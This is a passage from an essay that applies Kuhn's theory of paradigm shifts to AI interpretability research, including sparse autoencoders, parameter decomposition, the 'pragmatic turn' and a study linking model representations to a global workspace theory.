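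Gurnee and colleagues point out that some connection with speech was inevitable, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, when they suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They compare this part to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

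The study supports part of Sharkey's account. Gurnee and colleagues describe their word directions as a subset of the sparse features that superposition predicts, so they still use the second wave's vocabulary a year after its supposed crisis began. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the neuroscientific theory of Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions.

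Yet Anthropic invited the two neuroscientists to provide independent perspectives, as one would invite experts from another field. The theory they contributed is about conscious access, which is not among the ideas Sharkey says interpretability inherited. In this case, interpretability and neuroscience look like two communities that communicate unusually well.

### Did the specialty change its paradigm?

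The five conditions for a paradigm shift give a different result for each of the three changes.

| Condition | From neurons to sparse autoencoders | From autoencoders to parameter decomposition | The pragmatic turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing community | Yes, though it grew enormously | Mainly Sharkey and his collaborators so far | Yes, at Google DeepMind |
| Earlier shared matrix | Features and circuits | Sparse directions in activations | The aim of reverse-engineering networks |
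| Anomalies | Polysemantic neurons | Splitting, absorption, no definition of a feature | Persistent error and weak practical results |
| New exemplar | Toy models of superposition | Not widely adopted | Candidates, such as finding hidden goals |
| Loss of common measure | Slight | Possible | Considerable |

The move to sparse autoencoders comes closest to meeting all five criteria. Olah helped write defining papers before and after it, the anomaly was specific, and hundreds of people adopted the new method. But researchers gave up very little. They still studied features and circuits and looked for the inputs that most strongly activate each feature, though they now identified features with directions instead of single neurons. An early finding that a certain neuron detects curves still holds. Kuhn would probably have called this normal science.

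Sharkey anticipates this by suggesting that normal science consists of many small paradigm shifts within a larger one. Kuhn allowed for revolutions in very small groups, but a revolution still had to replace existing ideas with incompatible ones. If every successful new method counts as a small shift, we can no longer distinguish solving a puzzle from changing the rules.

Parameter decomposition could bring a deeper change, in what counts as a feature. Suppose researchers can tell from a model's activations whether a text uses British spelling, but no later computation uses this information. A researcher who defines features as readable directions would count it as a feature, while one who defines them by mechanisms would not. If some mechanisms also respond to properties that no single direction captures, the two definitions overlap, but each includes features that the other excludes. This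 resembles Kuhn's example of the word "planet". So far, though, Braun and colleagues compare their method with its rivals using the same measures of error and sparsity, and both sides can interpret the results.

The pragmatic turn involves the clearest disagreement about standards and the clearest conversions. The DeepMind researchers had worked on autoencoders themselves, so their change of direction, unlike the rise of machine-learning alignment, didn't depend on newcomers. But they gave up a goal without finding a better way to reach it, and others in the specialty still pursue it. The most likely outcome is a split in which one branch tries to explain networks and the other uses whatever tools work on safety problems. Lindsey's team already combines the two approaches, since it explores freely and uses practical tasks mainly as a final check.

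Even so, interpretability has a better claim than most of AI safety to be a community in Kuhn's sense. Its members share a technical literature and a model problem that newcomers can work through, and they recognize many of the same failures. But this would not give AI safety as a whole a paradigm, because someone who drafts regulations or proves theorems about idealized agents can't use an autoencoder as a model for solving their own problems. A complete account of a network's mechanisms would also leave open what the network ought to do, which is much of what alignment researchers disagree about. And if interpretability is a specialty of machine learning or neuroscience, a revolution in interpretability would belong mainly to the history of that field.

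Interpretability could still disrupt neighboring fields. Claude's testers relied on a measurement that had stopped working, and an interpretability technique partly repaired it. But they could use the repaired test without learning what a feature is or caring whether anyone can define one, much as Kuhn's astronomers could accept X-rays without changing their paradigm.
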